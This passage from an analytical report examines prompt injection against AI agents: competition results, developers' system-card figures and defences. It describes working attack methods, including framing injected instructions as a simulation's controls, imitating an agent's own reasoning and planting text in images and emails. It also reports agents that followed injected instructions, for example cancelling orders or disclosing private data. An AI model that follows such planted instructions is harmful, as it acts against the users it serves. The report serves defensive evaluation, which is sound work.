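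The jobs and the planted actions also differed, so the screenshots may not be the cause. Participants had to write their attacks as text, which the agent saw on a page. They could not submit a doctored photograph, a recording or a video, so the competition provides no evidence about attacks that use those media.

### Attacks that worked on other models

After the competition, the researchers collected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They tried these on all 13 models and two others, but didn't use the screenshot attacks on models without image input.

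Attacks that worked on a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 attacks collected against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on a weaker model seldom worked on resistant ones. Those collected against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a product uses therefore has good reason to practise on the most resistant one available.

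Across the whole collection, the success rate was 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5, 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL. These rates depend partly on which models the attacks had first succeeded against. For 344 attacks that was Gemini 2.5 Pro and for only 44 it was Opus 4.5, so most of the attacks tested on Opus 4.5 had never succeeded against a model as resistant. At least half of the 44 worked on Opus 4.5 again, so under 2 per cent of the collection accounted for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures.

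Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation and presented the injected instructions as the simulation's controls. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. They recommend limiting what agents can do as well as training them to resist prompt injection.

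A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded in 8.5 per cent of attempts on Gemini and 4.8 per cent on Kimi. Claude models with similar ability had similar attack success rates, so the developer's training methods probably matter more than ability.

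### Whether the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation up to the injection and see which tools the agent had used. They also knew the exact action they had to cause, including details such as the identifier of the email to mark as read. Someone planting text on a public web page would have to guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked companies to turn off any filters they normally run around their models.

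The organisers turned reasoning off for all but three of the participating models, to be fair to models that cannot reason at length before answering. It's unclear whether this helped the attackers. When the researchers reran the collected attacks on Kimi K2, the success rate was 35 per cent without reasoning and 30 per cent with it, but results from one model are weak evidence about the others.

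An attacker with less information than the participants would probably do worse. But it is doubtful that the published rates are an upper bound for attackers with more skill or time, because of how the organisers counted attempts. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8 per cent of submissions. The organisers divided by all attempts to get the published rates, so attempts that participants chose not to submit count as failures. A real attacker who can practise in private needs to plant only the final version of an attack.

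The rates also combine attempts by experts and beginners. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity, and people could choose which models and scenarios to attack. The researchers didn't test attacks that develop over several turns, which they note have worked well elsewhere. The number of successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the competition ended, so the attackers had not run out of ideas.

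For the same reason, 0.5 per cent is a poor forecast of what happened to Opus 4.5 in any one scenario. The main results cover 37 scenarios, because the researchers left out four from a pilot round. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had succeeded independently with the same probability, the share of scenarios with at least one success would have been about

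1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 0.80.

The actual share was 35 per cent (13 of the 37). Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, but Opus 4.5 was evidently much easier to attack in some scenarios than in others.

OpenAI has since tested GPT-5.1 against GPT-Red, a model it trains to find attacks, on an internal copy of the arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13 per cent. OpenAI had not used these scenarios to train GPT-Red.

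The human figure of 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with the competition's data. The collection contains 109 attacks that beat GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so people must have beaten it in at least 13 scenarios, or about a third of the total. OpenAI may have given the human attacks fewer tries or counted them differently. The advantage of automation may therefore be smaller than the gap between 84 and 13 per cent, but 84 per cent of scenarios is still far more than a reader would expect from the rates per attempt.

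The published rates are averages across participants who knew more about their targets than most outsiders would, but who had only three weeks and mostly worked by hand. A well-equipped attacker could therefore succeed more often.

### Scores in later system cards

Gray Swan planned to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and models, and developers now report results from attacks collected in the later rounds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, uses 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios, all from the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic chose attacks that worked on many models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, uses 1,810 attacks from the first-quarter round and another round in April.

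Both companies estimate the chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged over the scenarios. The results below are for 15 attempts. The Claude Fable 5 score comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reproduces Anthropic's chart.

| Model | Anthropic's test, 1,130 attacks | OpenAI's test, 1,810 attacks |
|---|---|---|
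| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | see below |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

A single attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate for one attempt was higher than Opus 5's rate for 15.

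OpenAI's chart reportedly gives Opus 5 a score of 4.8 per cent, more than double Anthropic's figure of 2.0 per cent. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra's rate of 8.5 per cent is less than twice that of Opus 5 when both face the same attacks. Comparing Astra's rate with Anthropic's figure would make Astra seem about four times as vulnerable.

The most likely reason for the mismatch is the choice of attacks. Anthropic used only the first-quarter set, while OpenAI added the April one. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores support this explanation, because they were also higher in OpenAI's test (27.0 per cent) than in Anthropic's (20.0 per cent). If each company had tested in a way that favoured its own products, OpenAI's model should have done better in OpenAI's test.

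The size of Sol's rise gives a rough idea of how much harder the April attacks were to resist. Suppose that OpenAI's set contains all 1,130 of Anthropic's attacks and 680 from April, and that each part counts in proportion to its size. If *r* is Sol's rate on the April part, then

(1,130 × 20.0 + 680 × *r*) ÷ 1,810 = 27.0,

and *r* is about 39 per cent, nearly twice the rate on the older attacks. This is only a rough estimate, since both companies average over scenarios and a scenario with few attacks counts as much as one with many.

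Safeguards may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have had them. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. Astra's 8.5 per cent is therefore closer to what a customer would get, while Opus 5's 2.0 per cent is for the model alone. Anthropic also warns against comparing its result for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the others, because participants had attacked that model when they created the attacks.

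All the published scores combine screenshots, tools and code, so a business that wants an agent to operate a browser can't tell how the agent would do on screenshots alone. Looking at screenshots separately made a large difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the original competition.

Fifteen attempts is also a small number. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within 10 and 63 per cent within 100. The same model's rate in the competition was 0.5 per cent per attempt. A benchmark's single-attempt rate can be much higher because it leaves out early drafts and keeps attacks that have already worked at least once.

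### How a fixed set of attacks ages

An attack set becomes less useful as models get better at resisting it. Anthropic has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because several generations of Claude had scored too close to perfect for the test to distinguish between them. The newer benchmark may also become too easy. Opus 5 had already left little room for improvement, and Anthropic later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the benchmark.

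A score near zero could mean that a model resists prompt injection in general or only the attacks in the set. Gray Swan gives each partner company the attacks that succeeded against its own models in the competition, along with attacks on models that anyone can download. The company can train its next model to resist these attacks, which benefits users, but a better score on the same attacks is then weak evidence of how the model would handle new ones.

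Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can create a false sense of security, and its own results show how a model can rank well on a fixed set but poorly in another test. On the benchmark's 1,130 attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.6 per cent against Mythos 5 and 5.9 per cent against Sonnet 5. In an internal browser test in which attackers could adapt, with safeguards off, 29.7 per cent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against Sonnet 5. The two tests differ in more than the attackers' ability to adapt, since one covers only browsing, but a customer who chose a browsing agent by its benchmark score would still have picked the model that did far worse in the browser test.

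Keeping the attacks secret slows the benchmark's ageing. Gray Swan has published the software that runs the original competition's tests, but only 95 of the attacks, all of which worked on Qwen3 VL and failed on every closed model. It offers to run the full set on request. Withholding the rest keeps the strongest attacks away from criminals, but outside researchers can't repeat the full tests themselves and must rely on Gray Swan or the developers.

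New attacks keep a benchmark from going out of date but make scores from different rounds hard to compare. If a company reports an attack success rate of 5 per cent in one quarter and 8 per cent in the next, its new model may be worse or the attacks may be better. Testing an older model on the new attacks as well, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, helps to show which. This retesting will be needed repeatedly, because models change as quickly as the attacks do. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

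## What the developers test and publish

Besides the Gray Swan scores, OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of their own prompt injection tests in system cards. They run these tests with more access than outsiders have. OpenAI's tests of words in images go back to the card it published with GPT-4V in September 2023.

### Screenshots of forbidden requests

OpenAI tested whether users could get around GPT-4V's refusals by putting a request in a picture. It turned a large set of jailbreaks already used in text into screenshots and checked whether the model refused them. It did the same with a set of requests that the model was supposed to refuse. The model and its surrounding refusal system together refused every request in this second set, which met the company's target.

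Before release, OpenAI trained the model on forbidden requests that mixed words and pictures. To create them, it used GPT-4 to pick out the two most harmful phrases in a written request, then replaced those phrases with images from the web. A photograph of a knife, for example, might replace the word "kill". After this training, the model refused 97.2 per cent of requests for illicit advice in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI also added a program that transcribes any words in an uploaded picture so its moderation software can score them.

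These measures do little against a stranger's instruction, because it usually contains nothing forbidden. Moderation software is unlikely to flag an instruction on a résumé to recommend the candidate. A refusal rate is also the wrong measure, because a recruiter wants the model to ignore the hidden line and assess the candidate, not refuse the résumé. GPT-4V could pass OpenAI's test and still follow the instruction in Feldman's résumé, as it did a few weeks later.

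Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and people with low vision, had been trying out OpenAI's GPT-4V since March 2023. By September, its 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. A sighted tenant might notice an instruction added to a notice, but a blind tenant depends on the model to report it, so an attacker wouldn't need to hide the text. OpenAI published testers' complaints about errors, such as a menu item that didn't exist, and Be My Eyes' warning not to rely on the tool for prescriptions or allergens. The user was the attacker in all the tests of text in images that OpenAI described, and it reported no test of whether a menu or notice could instruct the model.

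### OpenAI's tests in 2026

Developers now test separately for third-party, or indirect, injection. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that resistance to indirect injection by its automated attacker, GPT-Red, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent of queries. Failures fell from about one query in 27 to one in 480. At that rate, an attacker who could get 10,000 agents to read an injection would still expect about 21 successes.

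Astra resisted direct injection in 99.99 per cent of cases, and an attack from a third party was about 21 times as likely to work as one from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OpenAI's previous generation, with low success rates for attacks typed into a chat and higher rates for those that arrived through tools and outside content.

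OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, which makes the 99.79 per cent harder to interpret. In its tests of fixed jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check whether the resistance carried over. It describes no such check for the injection test, so part of the score may reflect Astra's training against the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to produce.

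Attacks from outside did work more often. If an average attempt succeeds 0.21 per cent of the time, 15 attempts can break at most

15 × 0.21 ≈ 3.2 per cent

of scenarios, however the successes are spread. Astra's figure on Gray Swan's benchmark was 8.5 per cent, even with safeguards on. Some of that difference is to be expected from a collection of proven attacks.

The card's alignment section includes another relevant test. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task without internet access and left it a copy of a message board, on which other agents had supposedly posted instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. In runs where the models found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52 per cent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI treats this as a problem of communication between agents, but it is also indirect injection, because the instructions are in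 material the agent came across during a user's task.

OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board scenario to provoke bad behaviour, so 52 per cent isn't a typical rate for Sol. The GPT-Red figures aren't typical either, because they depend on the attacks and tasks OpenAI chose. A customer who saw only one of these tests would get a very incomplete idea of how the model handles a stranger's instructions.

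OpenAI tests images separately. For Astra, it reused tests introduced with its ChatGPT Agent, in which a user makes a forbidden request through a combination of text and pictures, and OpenAI checks whether the reply is safe. As in 2023, the attacker is the user. Astra generally did better than Sol. It did slightly worse on hateful content, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In its sections on vision, robustness and the agents called Dots, OpenAI gives no separate injection figure for images or for voice.

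### An inbox full of attacks

Dots are agents that work continuously for a user. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can use connected apps such as email and Slack. A Dot reads new messages without waiting for a request, so an attacker's email can reach it even if the user never asks about that email.

OpenAI ran 100 simulations in which a Dot received 500 emails. In each simulation, 334 emails were harmless, and GPT-Red had written the other 166 to obtain private information, get mail forwarded or divert a payment. GPT-Red had information about the Dot's tools and the rules for when the Dot had to ask the user for confirmation. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. OpenAI also had GPT-Red repeatedly rewrite individual emails based on the Dot's responses, and all 2,638 of those attempts failed too.

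A result of zero doesn't rule out a small risk. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because at that rate *n* failures in a row would happen only one time in 20. For 16,600 emails the limit is 0.018 per cent. But the emails in one inbox weren't independent. A third of them were hostile, and an agent that has just flagged ten suspicious messages may be more likely to flag the eleventh than to flag a single attack in a week of ordinary mail. If each of the 100 inboxes counts as one trial, the limit is 3 per cent of inboxes.

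The rewriting test partly addresses this objection, because each new version went to a Dot that had seen none of the earlier attacks. But those attempts came from only 100 chains of rewriting, and successive versions of an email are likely to resemble each other.

Human testers seem to have had more success, at least at first. They found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI then changed the confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios successfully. Dots resisted instructions in attachments and hidden text, and the testers failed to get data sent from an OpenAI address to a Gmail address. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, and says that exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several apps. It doesn't say how often the testers succeeded,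 or whether any of the attachments were images.

### Anthropic's tests on a graphical interface

Anthropic reports its results by type of use, and they can differ greatly. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, it recorded no successful attacks in its coding test, even when the attacker had 200 attempts at each goal. The rates given earlier for a graphical interface, 17.8 per cent on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 without safeguards, come from the same card. VentureBeat welcomed the breakdown because, it said, nobody had quantified the risk before.

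Both tests used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan that learns from a model's responses. On the graphical interface, about a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the chance of a given scenario doing so would have been only about 10⁻¹⁷.

The number of scenarios helps to explain this. Anthropic's later cards give it as 14, and 78.6 per cent is 11 out of 14, so three scenarios apparently survived 200 attempts each. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of success per attempt in each of those three was probably below 1.5 per cent. Nearly all the successes must have come from the other 11, at an average rate of about

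17.8 × 14 ÷ 11 ≈ 23 per cent.

Anthropic doesn't describe the 14 scenarios, so a business can't tell whether its own agent's tasks are more like the 11 in which attacks succeeded or the three in which none did. A list of those three might be more useful to a customer than the percentages.

With safeguards on, 9.7 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 8 of the 14 scenarios were breached within 200 attempts. The safeguards nearly halved the success rate for a single attempt but protected only three more scenarios against a persistent attacker. In the eight scenarios that were still breached, about 17 per cent of attempts succeeded on average. All of this is uncertain because there were so few scenarios. Even if the 14 are a fair sample of such tasks, 8 out of 14 is compatible with a true breach rate anywhere from about 29 to 82 per cent.

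Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often against real users than in the test, because the test's attacker had optimised its attacks against Claude, the agent could always find the planted text, and the scenarios were simpler than real tasks. That expectation seems right for most criminals, but anyone can pay for access to Claude and practise on it, so optimising attacks against it isn't hard.

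Later models did much better. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that 7.14 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, in 7 of the 14 scenarios. For Opus 5, 0.54 per cent succeeded, all in one scenario. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported two successes in 2,800 attempts (0.07 per cent), each in a different scenario.

Safeguards made little difference to these later results. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight scenarios with safeguards on and seven with them off, a difference presumably due to chance. Two attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded either way. At such low rates, 14 scenarios are too few to show whether one model is safer than another, and Anthropic treats the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 as noise.

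### Browsers

Anthropic changed its test of browser agents between its February and July cards, so the higher success rate in July does not show that the agents had become easier to attack. Without safeguards, 0.29 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the February card and 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8 in the July card.

The February test had 389 scenarios, and an automated attacker got ten attempts at each. For the July test, Anthropic used 129 scenarios that it had kept out of training and chosen so that the agent would always see the attack. The attacks came from professional testers. Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8 on this harder test. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.70 per cent of attempts, across 11 of the scenarios.

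Anthropic then repeated the July test with auto mode on, its strongest set of safeguards, which checks both what the agent reads and what it is about to do. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios. By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent of scenarios, and this limit applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. The Decoder therefore went too far when it suggested in its headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards but in only one with auto mode on, so most of the protection for that model came from the safeguards.

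The tests used Claude Cowork, a product in which Claude works on a user's computer and browser. Cowork always checks incoming content for injections, but users can leave auto mode off. Anthropic published browser results with every safeguard off, which no customer has, and with auto mode on. Customers who use Cowork without auto mode have a level of protection between these two, and neither card gives a figure for it.

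Anthropic's September test used 110 scenarios, with attacks that testers had first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 again had no failures with auto mode on, while its predecessor, Fable 5, had one.

Without safeguards against injection, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but 21 of those successes were against an older Claude model. The product passes a request to an older model when a classifier flags it as possibly related to hacking or biology, which happened in about 16 per cent of attempts, or roughly 176. The success rate was about 12 per cent for those attempts and 0.9 per cent for the ones Fable 5.1 handled. A safeguard against misuse had therefore made the product easier to inject. Testing the model alone wouldn't have revealed this, which is a good reason to test whole products.

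In the browser tests, the planted text reached the agent through screenshots or the page's text. Anthropic doesn't separate the two, so the results don't show whether an agent that works only from screenshots is safer.

### Results that changed with the test

Anthropic has published three attack success rates for Opus 5 on the same 40 coding scenarios, all measured without its safeguards against prompt injection. In July, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded. In September the rate was 2.68 per cent, probably because the test now included requests that the product passes to Opus 4.8. Gray Swan had also trained a stronger version of the attacker, Shade, by training it for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic reported a 90.93 per cent success rate for that version, with at least one success in every scenario.

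Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios. Few real attackers could prepare so thoroughly. But the result shows that the low rates in July depended on the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength. The same may be true of Opus 4.6's perfect coding score in February.

A stronger attacker had already raised measured success rates in a similar way for the graphical interface. Before February, Anthropic used an older attacker, which never succeeded against Opus 4.5 when the model reasoned at length before acting. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one and tested Opus 4.6 against both. With extended reasoning off and no safeguards, the success rate for a single attempt was 0.29 per cent with the old attacker and 20.0 per cent with the new one. Within 200 attempts, the old attacker succeeded at least once in 7.14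 per cent of scenarios and the new one in 85.7 per cent.

Some results were also wrong because runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it. Gray Swan discovered the mistake, which happened because a default setting had changed. The July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39 per cent on the graphical interface without reasoning. The corrected figure in September was 3.57 per cent, about nine times as high. Until then, a business that turned reasoning off to save money would have relied on the wrong figure.

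Both companies also drop tests that have become too easy. OpenAI no longer reports two injection tests from earlier cards, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score close to perfect on them. An Anthropic card from before Opus 5 has a section on a live bug bounty in which participants attacked the company's latest model. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the July card, so customers had to judge the new model without bounty results.

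Both companies have newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and GPT-6.2 followed eight days later. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the Anthropic models' card, which again covers prompt injection in agents. The September results may be a poor guide to either company's current model, especially if the tests have changed again.

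### The published results side by side

Anthropic's cards also include some results for competitors' models on Gray Swan's benchmark. The strongest competitor in the September results was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic doesn't mention Gemini 4 or xAI's Grok in its discussion of these results. The Anthropic models in the table had extended reasoning on, except for Opus 4.6 in the browser. Where a cell has two values, the first is without safeguards against injection and the second is with them.

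| Developer and product | Where the attack appeared | Attempts | Safeguards | Who tested | Attacker's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4V (2023) | Screenshots of the user's own forbidden requests | Not stated | On | OpenAI | 0% of requests |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Third-party content, all types combined | Counted per query | Not stated | OpenAI | 0.21% of queries |
| OpenAI, Dots | Emails | 166 per inbox | Confirmation rules on, others not stated | OpenAI | 0 of 100 inboxes |
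| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 per scenario | Off / on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker | 11 / 8 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July) | Graphical interface | 200 per scenario | Off / on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker | 1 / 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | Graphical interface | 200 per scenario | Off / on | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's attacker | 2 / 2 of 14 scenarios |
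| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, screenshots or page text | 10 per scenario | Off / on | Anthropic | 11 / 3 of 389 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 in Cowork (July) | Browser, screenshots or page text | 10 per scenario | Off / auto mode | Anthropic, with professional testers | 11 / 0 of 129 scenarios |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 in Cowork | Browser, screenshots or page text | 10 per scenario | Off / auto mode | Anthropic, with professional testers | 10 / 0 of 110 scenarios |
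| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Code, tools and screens combined | 15 per scenario | Any in the public service | Gray Swan's benchmark | 9.2% of scenarios |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Code, tools and screens combined | 15 per scenario | Any in the public service | Gray Swan's benchmark | 16.5% of scenarios |

The rows don't form a ranking. OpenAI's 0.21 per cent is a share of queries from its own attacker, while Anthropic's results are counts of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark were tested against different sets of attacks, so even those two rows aren't directly comparable.

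### How far to trust the developers' figures

Developers can run tests that outsiders can't. When an outside researcher's attack on Cowork fails, the researcher may not know whether the model ignored the instruction or a safeguard blocked it. Anthropic can find out by running the same attack with the safeguards off. Developers can also test on a large scale before release, as OpenAI did when it delivered 50,000 emails to Dots. Their tests also largely avoid the two main weaknesses of the academic experiments, old models and missing product software.

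The companies have also published unfavourable results. Anthropic chose to report the attacker that beat Opus 5 in 91 per cent of attempts, and it explained the reasoning error as well as correcting it. It also stated that Sonnet 5, an older model, resisted browser attacks better than Opus 5 when neither had safeguards. These disclosures don't prove that nothing is missing, but they make it less likely that the low rates come from a deliberate effort to make the models look good.

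A bigger problem is that the developer decides which uses to test, how strong the attacker is and when a test has become too easy. Dropping an easy test is reasonable, but the tests change so often that customers can seldom follow one measure for more than a few months. Customers also can't rerun most of the tests, because the scenarios are private, as are most of Gray Swan's attacks.

The figures are most useful for comparing models within one card, where the developer has run the same attacks against each model. If Anthropic reports that 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70 per cent against Opus 5, the newer model is very probably harder to attack in a browser. The percentages are much less reliable for predicting what will happen to a customer, and they are of little use for comparing companies unless an outside group has run the same test on both companies' models.

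Developers publish few figures for images. The most informative is Anthropic's breakdown of results for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 1.0 per cent of scenarios overall, but in 4.1 per cent of those on a graphical interface, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding and none for other tools. A business choosing a screen-reading agent by the combined score would have underestimated the rate by a factor of four. The graphical-interface scenarios also covered only instructions on a screen. In their 2026 sections on prompt injection, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a success rate for instructions in an uploaded photograph, a recording or a live call.

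## Tests of the defences

Companies train their models to ignore planted instructions and use software that looks for attacks. Since neither works every time, they also limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. Researchers have tested all these defences, mostly with text, and the results depend heavily on whether the attacker could adapt to the defence.

### Training against an automated attacker

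A developer can show a model many injections during training and reward it for ignoring them. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes doing this with simulated web pages. The main difficulty is finding enough good attacks. If training repeats the same ones, the model may learn to recognise those and remain vulnerable to others.

OpenAI gets many of its attacks from GPT-Red, an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 that it trained to write them. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training method as self-play, because the attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing with each other.

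Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching a user's files, and one place where a stranger could have put text. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as making the defender send a private file to an outside server. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft. When it submits a final version, the training software checks that the attack changes only what a stranger could change, then runs the defender against it. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still finishes the user's task. Refusing everything therefore earns the defender no reward. The software then adjusts both models to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

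Once the defenders resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In early trials with a single defender, it tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, so OpenAI now trains it against many defenders. GPT-Red discovered that it could write text imitating the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender treats the attacker's plan as a decision it has already made. Ye and colleagues found the same weakness independently. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5 per cent of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 96 per cent.

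OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives the figures of 84 per cent for GPT-Red and 13 per cent for people as shares of scenarios. But Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as between average attack success rates, which would explain why the human figure is so low.

The special training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead over people. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could try drafts on the target. The researchers caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

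OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real product, an AI agent from Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation of the agent, GPT-Red got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The test involved one small business, attacked through text messages, but an outsider who could build a similar simulation might prepare an attack the same way.

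Training on GPT-Red's attacks helps less against unfamiliar attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections. On indirect injections from scenarios and classes of attack that OpenAI had excluded from training, GPT-5.6 failed on between 11 and just under 50 per cent, depending on the set. These sets contained especially strong attacks, and scoring errors may account for some of the failures. Even so, a customer whose product is unlike anything in OpenAI's training shouldn't expect a failure rate as low as 0.05 per cent.

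GPT-Red can also attack with images. OpenAI gave it an image generator, which it could use to redraw an advertisement in a screenshot or replace a shop receipt with a convincing copy that included the attacker's web address. Wallace and colleagues write that it has had less training in image attacks. They give no separate figure for how well GPT-5.6 resists these attacks, and they describe no audio attacks.

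### Detecting attacks and cleaning images

A classifier is a model that sorts material into categories, in this case safe and suspicious. It can inspect what the main model is about to read or do. A check on actions doesn't need to recognise the attack. If the user asked for a summary of a photographed notice and the agent tries to email a file, the mismatch is suspicious even if no check has detected the faint words in the photograph.

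Anthropic says the classifiers in Claude for Chrome look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. With Claude Opus 4.5 and these safeguards, about 1 per cent of attacks by an internal automated attacker succeeded, which the company said "still represents meaningful risk". It didn't publish a separate rate for images.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, compared several simpler ways to protect a model from words in images. They took 100 pictures of documents, paired each with an ordinary user question, and added a line of text designed to make the model use a particular tool, such as one that pays a bill, with details the attacker had chosen. They refined each line in up to 1,600 tries against the unprotected model, then tested the finished picture on the model with each defence added.

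| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Telling the model to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging the picture again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
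| The same, with a warning about text missing from the transcript | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

No defence brought the attack success rate near zero on all three models. Blurring the picture almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but not on Gemini, which could evidently still read the words. Blurring can also destroy fine print that the user wants the model to read.

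Surprisingly, a full transcript, with the injection still in it, protected the models better than one from which another model had removed suspicious lines. In both cases the main model also received the picture, so it still saw the attack even when the transcript was filtered. The full transcript presumably worked better because the model could learn from its label how to treat the injected words. Adding a warning to the filtered transcript improved protection, which fits this explanation.

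The researchers put each picture in the user's message. They didn't test pictures that arrive as tool results, but they expect the attack to work less well in that case because developers train models to give tool results less authority.

Altering an image works better against perturbation attacks, as Yang and colleagues showed when they tested JPEG compression. But an attacker who knows how a product alters images can prepare for it. Trail of Bits did this by making pictures whose hidden words appeared only after resizing.

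### When the attacker can adapt

Chen and colleagues didn't let the attacker adapt to the defences in the table, so the rates could be higher in practice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much higher by running adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some of the defences added warnings or markers to the prompt, and others trained the model on known attacks. The rest used filters or checks meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

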